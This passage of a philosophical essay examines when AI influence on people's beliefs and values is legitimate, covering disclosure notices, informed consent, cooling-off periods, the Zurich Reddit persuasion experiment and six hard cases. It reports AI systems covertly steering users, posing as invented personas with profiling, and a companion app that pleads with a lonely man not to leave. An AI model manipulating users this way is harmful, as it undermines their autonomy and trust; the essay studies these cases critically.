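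A defender could reply that the facts in the British experiment were one-sided, so people were right to discount them. This is a good reply, as a small calculation shows. Suppose Nadia has no opinion on a housing subsidy and hears of a study in which it worked. A neutral source would mention such a study with probability 0.6 if the subsidy works and 0.2 if it doesn't, so if she hears of it from that source, her confidence that the subsidy works should rise from 50% to 75%. An advocate looks for favourable studies and nearly always finds one, say with probability 0.95 if the subsidy works and 0.8 if it doesn't. If she hears of the study from the advocate, her confidence should rise only to about 54%, even though the study is just as real.

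This suggests a better version of the hypothesis, which is that disclosure weakens influence to the extent that the influence depended on people assuming the speaker was impartial. Some evidence hardly depends on that assumption. A man who thinks the Moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave may learn that the flag had a rod along the top. If he believes this, the rod explains the picture, even if he distrusts the motives of whoever told him. He has to rely much more on the source when he hears a claim about what most economists have found.

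The better version fits the conspiracy, economic and British results. It does not explain the shopping experiment, where knowing about the sponsorship should have made people discount the chatbot's praise heavily. People evidently do not always discount what they should, so the fact that an influence still works after disclosure is poor evidence that it is legitimate.

### Other explanations for the differences

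Wording must account for some of the variation. People who read that an AI has been told to change their opinion, and to hide this, have more reason to be suspicious than people who read that it is neutral and will try to persuade them. The medical experiments show that even equivalent statistics can have different effects when they are worded differently. But wording can't explain all of the variation, because the general warning from Orchinik and Rand was mild and still halved the shift.

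The topic may matter too. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings could work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes, which usually have decent arguments on both sides. The findings on conspiracy theories fit that idea, but a warning did reduce the correction of beliefs about trade deficits and rent control, which are also largely factual.

Hostility to the source is a better-supported explanation, because DiGiuseppe and Robison tested it within one experiment. Another group read that AI systems in general may be biased, with no party mentioned, and this warning weakened the correction significantly less than either partisan warning did. People seem to have resisted the AI partly because it appeared to be on the other side. But hostility can't explain why the general political warning also weakened the correction, since it named no opponent.

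Conversation also differs from autocomplete. People who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can argue with it, and they did in both experiments that measured this. A writing assistant gives them nobody to argue with and puts its claims into their own essays. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. A warning beforehand wouldn't necessarily prevent any of these.

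Williams-Ceci also wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Warnings at the moment of steering reduced compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, but a briefing beforehand did not reduce it significantly. Requiring a written response to each warning didn't help either.

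80% of the participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received warnings reported no more awareness afterwards. People can apparently resist steering that they don't identify. The groups had only about 30 people each, too few to show much about which design is best. Timing can't be decisive in general, since a single warning beforehand worked in the political conversations.

Most of these results fit the explanation that a disclosure helps when it tells people something new and they have both the chance and the means to resist. Political conversations offer both. Autocomplete takes away the chance, and few shoppers have the means to rebut praise for a novel they haven't read. People shown the tissue pictures had the means because they could look for themselves. Conspiracy believers could argue too, but the chatbot gave specific answers to their arguments.

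This explanation comes after the fact, so it needs its own test. Researchers could randomly assign a chatbot to argue accurately or misleadingly about the same claim, then show the same notice to half the people in each group. If the notice acts as a filter, it should reduce the influence of misleading arguments more than that of accurate ones. None of these experiments made that comparison.

### What disclosure can protect, and at what cost

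On present evidence, telling Nadia that her chatbot has instructions to change her vote might halve the effect of one conversation. That reduction is useful, but the British participants still moved 6.3 points after reading the chatbot's instructions. Disclosure offers some protection against AI errors that people can check. It offers much less, if any, against biased writing tools and sponsored recommendations, so operators would have to remove the bias or promotion.

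Repeated use could weaken even the protection that disclosure gives against political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to the notice, and their experiment covered only one conversation. But participants also had to complete at least two rounds with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some people would leave as soon as they read the notice, so disclosure would protect people more than these figures suggest.

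A disclosure notice that weakens all AI influence equally helps only if most of that influence is misleading. Suppose each conversation moves people 10 points, towards the truth in 80% of cases and away from it in the rest. The average movement is 6 points towards the truth, and a notice that halves all influence cuts this to 3. If only 30% of conversations were accurate, people would move an average of 4 points away from the truth, and the notice would reduce this to 2.

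In the economic experiment, the stronger warning kept about 12 of every 100 people with a strong misconception from giving it up. The researchers had used only accurate statements and genuine photographs, but Altman's donations were no guide to whether the chatbot was right about rent control. Similarly, telling Nadia that the rival party paid for a claim about hospital waiting times could make her reject it even if it is true.

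Some warnings also make people trust AI less in general. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about partisan bias slightly reduced participants' trust in AI and their willingness to let it challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust after a warning about selective persuasion, which suggests that this kind of warning reduces general trust less. They did not test whether it also makes people resist accurate corrections.

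Disclosure may hurt honest operators more than dishonest ones. After reading about the chatbot's instructions, the British participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties against it. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction, while a campaign that lied about its aim would avoid it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

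## Informed consent to having one's beliefs or values changed

A user could know exactly who pays for her chatbot and what it aims to do without ever having agreed to let it change her politics. Doctors normally need a patient's agreement before they operate, and bioethicists have worked out in detail what makes such agreement valid. Their account applies fairly well to people who ask an AI system to change their beliefs or values, but less well to people who merely use one.

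### What a valid request would involve

Suppose Omar, a lawyer, can't enjoy a weekend when a colleague has just won a promotion. He asks an AI coach to make him care less about status, and the coach proposes to talk with him every evening for six months.

In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) distinguish two meanings of the term. In the institutional meaning, consent is any approval that satisfies the rules, such as a signature on the right form. In the second, a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling the decision. Clicking "I agree" can satisfy the first meaning while falling far short of the second, which is what matters for Omar.

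Omar must first have the capacity to understand the choice and make it. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults have this capacity, as Hawkins and Charland (2008) note in *Decision-Making Capacity*. The presumption would be weaker if he signed up drunk at three in the morning after losing a promotion.

The operator must then disclose whatever is material to Omar's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for this: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given his own aims. AI coaching is too new to have settled customs, so the first standard offers Omar little. The third suits him better because, if he pays for his mother's care, he will want to know whether earlier users ended up earning less.

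Omar also has to understand what the operator tells him. Participants in medical trials often believe the trial exists to treat them, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Omar might similarly expect to keep his ambition and lose only the pain of falling behind, but successful coaching could leave him not wanting promotion.

Omar's agreement must also be voluntary. If his firm offers the coach and he fears that refusing would look bad, his consent is doubtful even if nobody threatened him. The coach could also pressure him. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that when hidden influence has steered a user towards consenting, the decision isn't really the user's, however well informed he is. This would apply to Omar if he consented after a free trial in which the coach kept hinting that ambition was ruining his life.

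Finally, he must authorise the change. If he tells a general-purpose assistant, "I wish I didn't care so much about all this," he is complaining, and an assistant that then starts trying to change his values has no authorisation. Doctors have made a similar mistake. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians said that informed consent involved the patient giving permission. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient.

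### Agreeing to values one has never had

Even a careful disclosure may not tell Omar what it will be like to have the new values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by going through it and also changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. People usually decide by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for them. Would-be parents can't reliably imagine being parents, and they don't know whether to judge by their present preferences or by the ones they would have after having a child.

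*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) applies this to medicine. In one study, smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit about seven times took psilocybin as part of their treatment. Those who succeeded often said afterwards that quitting was among the least important effects. Jacobs concludes that patients can authorise such a treatment, but can't fulfil the other purpose of informed consent, which is to choose what fits their own values.

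Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough to consent, because they know that their present state is bad, that they want to leave it, and that the treatment is an effective way to do so. Other philosophers make a similar point by imagining a mystery box. They argue that if everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, it is reasonable to look. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason is relying on other people's verdicts, and that a choice about who to become should be one's own.

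Villiger's reply seems right about Omar. He knows how miserable he is, and caring less about status is the purpose of the coaching, whereas the smokers' new priorities were a side effect. But the reply applies only to the change Omar asked for. He might also lose interest in his ambitious friends, or in his marriage to one of them. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants reported that their values had changed for the better and 5% for the worse.

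The slow pace of coaching helps protect Omar. In *Expanding transformative experience* (2019), the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue that many transformations build up gradually, and Villiger notes that people can reconsider their consent at each stage of a gradual one. A single psychedelic session doesn't allow this. Omar can stop coaching in week 3 or week 20, but by week 20 he will already have most of the new values when he decides, so the later reviews protect him less.

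### When earlier and later selves disagree

Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Expecting his ideals to fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and only his wife can revoke it. He asks her never to revoke it, even if his older self begs her to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist.

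If he is literally right, consenting to a change of values is like consenting on behalf of a stranger. The philosopher Rebecca Chan takes a less drastic view. She holds that the two men are the same person but have different practical identities, meaning the aims and preferences that determine what is in their self-interest. Omar's later self will still have his debts and memories, but may disagree about whether the coaching was a good idea.

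Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, suggests that someone facing such a choice should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, much as a company or committee combines its members' views. The method amounts to a weighted average. Suppose the coach could go further than Omar asked and make him indifferent to his work altogether. Today's Omar gives that life 2 out of 10. The indifferent Omar would give it 10. Both today's Omar and his later self would give the milder change 7. If today's Omar has weight w, the extreme change scores

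2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w,

which is more than 7 whenever w is below 0.375.

So the answer depends on how much weight the present self gets, which the scores don't determine. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it needs their scores to share a scale. The method also has a problem when the adviser causes the change, because a low weight on the present self gives the coach a reason to produce a man who is easy to satisfy, as real-time reward did with Bob.

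Consent is about who may permit the coaching, which can be settled without deciding which life is best overall. At the start, only today's Omar can permit it. His later self can end the coaching from then on, but can't change the fact that he agreed to it.

### Consent that covers too much

Omar asked for a specific change, but most users of a general-purpose assistant never ask for any. They accept its terms to get help with tasks like planning meals and drafting emails, and it then influences them on whatever topics come up.

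Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar problem with personal data. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks can't foresee everything a model might later say in her voice. The analogy is loose, since she is worried about how others use her voice, not about changes to her mind. But a man who signs up for help with emails also can't foresee that he will later ask the assistant about his divorce.

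Operators can't assume that users would agree to have their beliefs or values changed. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". The other respondents did not consent to influence just by not objecting to it.

An assistant can't ask permission for every influence, because any choice of wording might influence someone. Medicine doesn't require this either. A patient who holds out her arm for a blood test has given sufficient consent, and health authorities run advertising campaigns without asking each citizen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for thorough consent gets stronger as an intervention becomes riskier, more consequential or more controversial in its values, and as the practitioner has more conflicts of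 interest and less supervision. By these criteria, an assistant can explain a tax form without asking first, but it should ask before a sustained effort to change someone's religion or how much they care about their work.

Consent by purpose would be a reasonable compromise. European data protection law already requires a company that relies on people's consent to get it for each purpose. Omar could accept coaching about status and refuse coaching about his marriage. The duration of an influence is a poor guide to when an assistant should ask for consent, since Teng and colleagues shifted people's moral judgements in five minutes. It is also impossible to seek permission for a leaning that nobody has noticed.

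### Before, during and after

A person who consents beforehand judges the influence by standards it hasn't touched, but knows least about what it will be like. If they approve of it afterwards, they know what it was like, but their standards have changed. Continuing consent, with a right to withdraw at any time, is an intermediate case, since the person has some experience of the influence and their standards may have partly changed.

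The right to withdraw is especially strong in research. One rationale is that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, even if they agreed to it earlier. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a substantial medical intervention is also normally impermissible once a competent patient refuses it, even if she had repeatedly consented to it before.

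Withdrawing consent stops further influence but does not undo changes already made, just as with switching off an AI companion. Pistilli and Trevelin find the same limit with data, since a trained model keeps traces of a person's data even after that person withdraws. The right to withdraw would protect Omar better if the coaching ended every month unless he renewed it, and if someone other than the coach asked him whether he wanted to.

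Approval afterwards is the weakest evidence of the three, because the influence may have produced it, as it did in Bob's case. Suppose there is an even chance that the coaching was good for Omar, and that he approves with probability 0.95 if it was. If bad coaching leaves his judgement alone, he approves of it with probability 0.2, and his approval raises the chance that the coaching was good from 50% to 83%. If bad coaching also makes him pleased with it, he approves with probability 0.9, and his approval raises the chance only to 51%. Jacobs makes the point with Paul's example of people deciding whether to become vampires, noting that a regret rate of zero among vampires is not very reassuring.

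Regret is stronger evidence than approval, because people who express it do so despite any pressure to approve. With the last set of numbers, if Omar regrets the coaching, the chance that it was good falls to 33%. An operator should therefore take complaints seriously from users whose beliefs or values have been changed, even if almost everyone is delighted.

A prediction that someone will approve of a change also cannot replace their consent. The same older encyclopedia entry describes hypothetical patients who refuse a treatment even though reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had it. Current medical ethics would still require doctors to respect their refusal. If predicted approval were enough, an AI system could justify changing people's beliefs or values without their consent by making them glad of the change afterwards.

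### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. Some people with bipolar disorder write similar directives, asking doctors to treat them in a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. In Parfit's example, a young nobleman signs a document that will give away the land he expects to inherit, and asks his wife not to let him revoke it if he later changes his mind.

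These people deliberately give up an easy way to reverse their decision. If even one such directive is legitimate, reversibility can't be strictly necessary for influence to be permissible, since Ulysses is better off without it while his ship passes the Sirens.

Ulysses' order to keep him tied to the mast is easy to respect because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him, the effect wears off once the ship has passed, and the sailors gain nothing by keeping him there. The case for holding Alice to her instruction to refuse her unhealthy food is weaker, because wanting a burger doesn't mean she has lost the capacity to decide, and she may have changed her mind by the time she cancels the instruction. The assistant could partly honour both requests by reminding her of the first, waiting twenty minutes, and then ordering the burger if she still wants it.

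Omar's case would be harder if he told the coach to continue for six months whatever he said later. An objection in month three might come from his old craving for status, or from discovering that ambition was holding his life together. Unlike the effect of the Sirens' song, his new outlook isn't expected to end, so he won't later be free of its influence and able to judge which it was. The operator also earns money for as long as he is bound to continue.

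The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers revocable waivers relatively easy to accept, but suggests that people may be unable to waive their right to leave a clinical trial. The right to stop a programme that is changing one's values seems at least as important. A directive could still bind Omar for a few days, long enough for a bad mood to pass, or require him to talk to a friend before quitting.

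A woman may write an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia, and then seem content once she has it. If the illness has made her a different person in the relevant sense, following the directive resembles imposing one person's wishes on another.

### Building time into consent

Consumer laws in the United States give buyers three days to cancel certain contracts. The legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses subject to these rules for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), and they reported that few customers cancel. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says this could mean either that businesses make better offers because customers could back out, or that the right does no good. Surveying sellers can't show which explanation is correct.

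Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, reports research from Deakin University in which customers offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when the alternative was subjectively better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. So it matters a great deal what happens if the customer does nothing. Omar would be better protected if the coaching began only when he confirmed his request a week later than if it began at once and he had a week to cancel. The coach would also have to not contact him during that week, because it could use the time to persuade him.

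Medicine sometimes puts the delay first in this way. Under long-standing federal rules, Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, pays for a sterilisation only if the patient signed the consent form at least 30 days earlier, with narrow exceptions. The rule followed scandals over coerced sterilisation, but it also prevents a woman who signs two weeks before her due date from having the operation when she gives birth, however sure she is. A month's delay would burden Omar much less, and it seems proportionate for a change meant to last decades, though it would be absurd for a conversation about restaurants.

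### Influence without consent in research

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits psychologists to deceive research participants only if the study has significant value and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive participants about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

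Debriefing, which means explaining a deception to participants afterwards, shows them some respect, but it doesn't mean they consented. A participant can withdraw her data, but a correction doesn't always remove a belief the deception gave her.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. The tests took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that in some comments the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or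 a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a model infer some users' age, gender, politics and other traits to tailor its replies. Their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent".

The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in late April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

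The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Before the study, its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. According to SWI swissinfo.ch, the committee promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before an experiment.

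Critics objected to the deception and the harm to the forum as well as the missing consent forms. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that manipulating people by deception is low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had harmed the forum, whose members must now wonder whether they are debating machines. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers had approval for arguments based on values but never sought it for the personalised replies. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must tell participants about risks even when these are low.

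The researchers' best argument appeals to the forum's purpose, because its members had consented to something. But people consent to an act under a description. These members had agreed to let strangers try to change their minds under rules that excluded AI-written comments, not to read invented testimony about rape from software that had profiled them.

Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier avoided this by recruiting volunteers, though volunteers know they are in a study and may behave differently. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show whether a real person would have changed her mind. There may be a case for briefly hiding that an argument came from an AI and then telling everyone who replied, although this would miss the many people who read the comments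 without replying. It is much harder to see how inventing a rape victim contributed enough to justify the deception.

### Children and people in crisis

A fourteen-year-old could make the same request as Omar, freely and with full understanding. Beauchamp and Faden would call her consent autonomous but invalid under most institutions' rules, because she is a minor. Some laws make exceptions for mature minors in particular medical decisions.

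In medicine, a parent usually gives permission and the child agrees as far as she can. This works less well for changes to values. A younger child doesn't yet have settled standards for judging a change, and her parents may want it for their own sake, for example if they ask a tutoring system to make her more obedient. Parents and schools shape children's values all the time without the children's consent, and most people accept this within limits. Consent therefore can't be what makes such influence acceptable. Its acceptability must depend more on whether it is good for the child and leaves her able to question it when she is older.

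Adults in crisis had settled values before it and will usually have them again. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without asking, on the assumption that she would agree if she could. By the same reasoning, a chatbot talking with a suicidal man may try hard to persuade him to stay alive and to call someone, even if he never agreed to persuasion. This permission extends only to keeping him safe that night, so the chatbot may not use his despair to convert him to a religion, even a consoling one. If he asks that night for help becoming a different person, the chatbot should put off the request until he has recovered enough to make it again.

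## Whether the criteria are enough: hard cases and rival standards

A chatbot that persuades a suicidal man to stay alive works quickly and without his consent, yet few people would object. Other influences satisfy all four conditions and still look wrong. Six cases show where applying the conditions leads to a different conclusion from ordinary moral judgement.

### Six cases

- Tutor: a school's AI tutor teaches evolution to a twelve-year-old whose parents reject it. In a 13-week term, her confidence in it rises from 10 to 90 out of 100.
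- Medical correction: a woman about to give up chemotherapy for a special diet asks an assistant about the diet. Within ten minutes it convinces her that the diet does not treat cancer.
- Therapy: a depressed man signs up for a therapy chatbot, and over 13 weeks his hopelessness falls by 30 points out of 100.
- Companion: a lonely man talks to a companion app whose training rewarded long conversations. Over two years he comes to prefer it to people.
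- Campaign: Nadia's chatbot opens with a notice that the rival party wants it to win her vote. She keeps talking and moves 6 points towards the party.
- Popular assistant: a developer announces that its assistant, which has a billion users, will encourage them to see eating meat as wrong. Users agree to this when they sign up, and the average user moves half a point a year out of 100.

In the table, the baseline is not using the system, reversibility means easy return, and the rate limit is 2 points a week.

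| Case | Easy return | Within the rate limit | Aim disclosed | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | No, she can't unlearn the evidence | No | Yes | No, the school enrolled her |
| Medical correction | No, for the same reason | No | Yes | Partly, she only asked a question |
| Therapy | No, if it works well | Narrowly no | Yes | Yes |
| Companion | On paper, he can delete the app | Yes | Partly, it mentions company but not time spent | Partly, to the app but not to dependence |
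| Campaign | Mostly, but she can't take back a vote | No | Yes | Yes |
| Popular assistant | Yes, for each user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The popular assistant meets the most conditions and the tutor meets the fewest, though many people would be far happier with the tutor. The reversibility criterion produces its oddest result when applied to therapy. A good therapist tries to make relapse harder, so more effective treatment fails the criterion more clearly.

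The campaign chatbot breaks the rate limit but otherwise resembles a canvasser wearing a party badge. None of the four conditions directly requires an influence to be truthful, so the chatbot's row would look much the same if it had lied to Nadia about hospital waiting times.

The companion is a bad influence, yet it meets most of the conditions, at least as the company's lawyers would read them. The man can delete the app in seconds, he changed slowly, and he accepted the terms. His continued use does not show that he is better off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that once a system can alter what people prefer, their engagement with it is not independent evidence of their welfare. The stronger the influence, the more it needs disclosure, reversibility, reflective endorsement, a way to contest it and separate measures of wellbeing.

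### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

If the popular assistant's influence is wrong, the four conditions are not sufficient even together. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong might defend the influence, but they should ask whether they would accept the same arrangement from a developer that encouraged a billion people to care less about animals.

The cases of the tutor and the medical correction count against requiring easy return, slow change or consent. A defender of these conditions could require only that the pupil be able to revise her belief when she meets good reasons, exempt accurate corrections from the speed limit, and let schools decide some things for children. These changes are sensible, but in these cases they all rely on someone judging that the evidence supports evolution and doesn't support the diet. The conditions were attractive partly because they seemed to avoid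 such judgements.

Disclosure is the criterion most likely to be necessary. If the therapy chatbot had treated the man while disguised as a word game, many people would object even if he recovered. But an operator can't disclose an aim that nobody has, and the example of the dieter's fridge shows that people don't need a notice for every instance of influence. A workable rule would require an operator with an aim to disclose it at the start.

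A condition is useful as evidence only if harmful influences fail it more often than good ones do. A rapid change in factual beliefs is doubtful evidence of harmful influence, because a good explanation can work in minutes. A rapid change in values may be better evidence. A man who gives away his savings to a cause days after first hearing of it has probably not thought about it enough.

### Whether the person could steer the change

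Some philosophers and AI researchers would start from a different standard. Ammann, for example, judges a change in values by how it happened, whatever the new value is. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. According to *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a change is illegitimate if the person cannot determine it herself and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes her ability to do so.

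Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One person suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. The first change is legitimate and the second is not. A third becomes obsessed after a recommender keeps showing them jazz videos, and Ammann finds this case ambiguous.

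Ammann is stricter about recommenders when discussing performative power, a firm's ability to change the population its algorithm makes predictions about. This power lets a firm make people easier to predict, where it could otherwise only learn from their past behaviour. For example, an assistant might narrow someone's tastes until he always orders a burger and fries. Ammann calls such changes illegitimate because the people affected played no meaningful part in them.

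A co-author of the 2022 work on safe shifts replied that many recommenders look only one step ahead, and that the clickbait they recommend may make people harder to predict. The co-author also argued that a benevolent firm would face the same problem, since nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

A deeper difficulty is that the standard may condemn too much. Children pick up manners and accents without actively choosing them, and adults absorb the values of a new workplace in much the same way. If legitimacy requires active involvement, much ordinary upbringing is illegitimate, and if it doesn't, Ammann needs another reason to object to the recommender. Being able to correct course at every moment also seems too much to ask, since a man who boards a plane to overcome his fear of flying can't get off halfway.

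### Whether the person accepts how the value arose

The philosopher John Christman asks what a person would think if she looked at how she came to want something. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

- she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
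- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance;
- her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) explains that Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. This version requires that a person be able to act on her basic values and commitments and reflect on them critically. If she reflected at length and without distortion on how a value arose, she must not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

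This standard handles the companion case well. Suppose the man read a full account of how his attachment grew, including the messages that arrived when he was loneliest and the companion's pleading when he tried to leave. If he then felt that he could not go on living by a preference formed that way, the preference is not autonomous by this standard. The pupil, looking back at age twenty, would see that she came to accept evolution because of lessons about fossils and heredity, and would probably not object.

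Christman's view also gives a reason to reject reversibility as a necessary condition. According to the review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he does not require that people be able to revise their commitments, because some commitments are too central to a person's identity. A devout woman who could not imagine losing her faith may still be autonomous.

The philosopher Paul Benson objects that people often don't resist the influences that harm them most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts his example of a successful student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a lot of time and money trying to acquire it. She is so convinced that her worth depends on her appearance that she would not have resisted the idea even if she had noticed herself absorbing it.

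One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, is that victims of oppression may not meet the conditions at all, because the conditions are strict about what prevents reflection. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether the student's upbringing distorted her reflection requires already knowing which influences distort and which educate. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), describes the related worry that oppression can distort a person's judgements about her desires as much as the desires themselves.

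Quante finds a further problem in the word "alienation". If only deep alienation counts, the kind that leaves someone without a settled sense of who she is, the condition is too weak, because a man who is merely uneasy about his AI companion still meets it. But if any reservation counts as alienation, hardly anyone is autonomous.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to apply a similar standard to real conversations. Its coding guide distinguishes distorted value judgements from genuine moral learning, in which a user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it and feels that the result represents her own values. It also excludes regret about an action that merely turned out badly. This is a workable way to sort chats, but someone whom a chatbot has thoroughly won over may also feel that his new values are his own, and a coder who sees only the transcript could classify the change as genuine moral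 learning.

### Later endorsement and accurate beliefs

Bob's conversion passes Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement but fails the test of epistemic integrity, because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate. So the two constraints together rule out his conversion but allow the tutoring and the medical correction, provided the pupil and the patient are later glad of them.

Kanwal and Tran defend endorsement by arguing that pleasant experiences can end in regret, while painful ones may later seem worthwhile. They measure a person's dissatisfaction by whether, looking back, she would prefer a readily available revision of what happened. The result depends on when someone asks her. The man with the companion might be content after two years and appalled after five. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed date only for simplicity.

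The popular assistant can satisfy both constraints. It need not say anything false about meat, and epistemic integrity does not cover moral disagreement. Users whose values have shifted may well endorse the shift. The constraints therefore work best on questions that facts can settle, and give little protection when a system changes only what people care about. Extending epistemic integrity to morality would cover these cases, but someone would then have to decide which moral views count as errors.

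### What a good tutor or assistant would do

Many people would judge the six cases by asking what each system is for. A tutor is supposed to change beliefs and a therapist to relieve despair, but changing users' views on eating meat is not a general assistant's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop this idea into a standard, arguing that developers should align each AI system with norms suited to its social role and that the people affected should negotiate those norms.

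One suggested ideal for a general AI assistant is a good human assistant. Such an assistant allows for being wrong about what the user values. When the user faces a hard choice between options that are difficult to compare, it helps the user decide without pretending to know the answer. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people's values too.

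The standard explains why Kanwal and Tran's baseline varies with context, and why the same argument can be acceptable from a campaign chatbot but unacceptable from a tax assistant. It also has some basis in current practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate chatbots' answers during training usually judge them against standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so developers are already teaching models a role.

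But AI companions have no settled role. A friend may tease, persuade and ask someone to stay a little longer, and a company that calls its product a friend could claim the right to do the same while earning money from every extra hour. Established roles can also have bad norms, since a society could once have agreed that a good governess taught girls to obey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected to agree on the norms, and suggest giving extra weight to the people most exposed to harm, but the pupil's parents and her biology teacher may never agree.

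The ideal also leaves open the hardest question, which is how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. A good assistant allows values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann on this point, and they acknowledge that the answer is not obvious.

### Do reversibility and rate limits avoid taking sides?

Reversibility and rate limits have a practical advantage over these standards. Nadia's old party and its rival disagree about taxes and schools, but both could accept a rule that no chatbot may move a voter more than 2 points a week. A regulator could enforce the rule without deciding which party is right, so neither would have to trust the regulator's politics.

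Philosophers make a similar case for content-neutral accounts of autonomy, which place no restrictions on what an autonomous person may value. The *Feminist Perspectives* entry explains that such accounts distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself correctly, and so protect people from interference meant for their own good. Many feminist philosophers favour them for this reason. On these accounts, a woman who chooses family over career can be as autonomous as one who chooses the opposite.

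The same literature also contains the best case against neutrality. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who stay with husbands who beat them. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. If a woman in her position asked an AI adviser about her marriage, a rate limit would slow any change in that view. Her husband, relatives and neighbours would face no such limit. If they kept reinforcing the old view, much of each small change would fade before the next one, and the adviser might never change her mind much.

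The rule is worded neutrally, but its effects are not always neutral, because it uses the world without the AI system as the reference point. Anything already wrong with that world becomes part of the standard. Kanwal and Tran concede that this happens with addiction, discrimination and violence.

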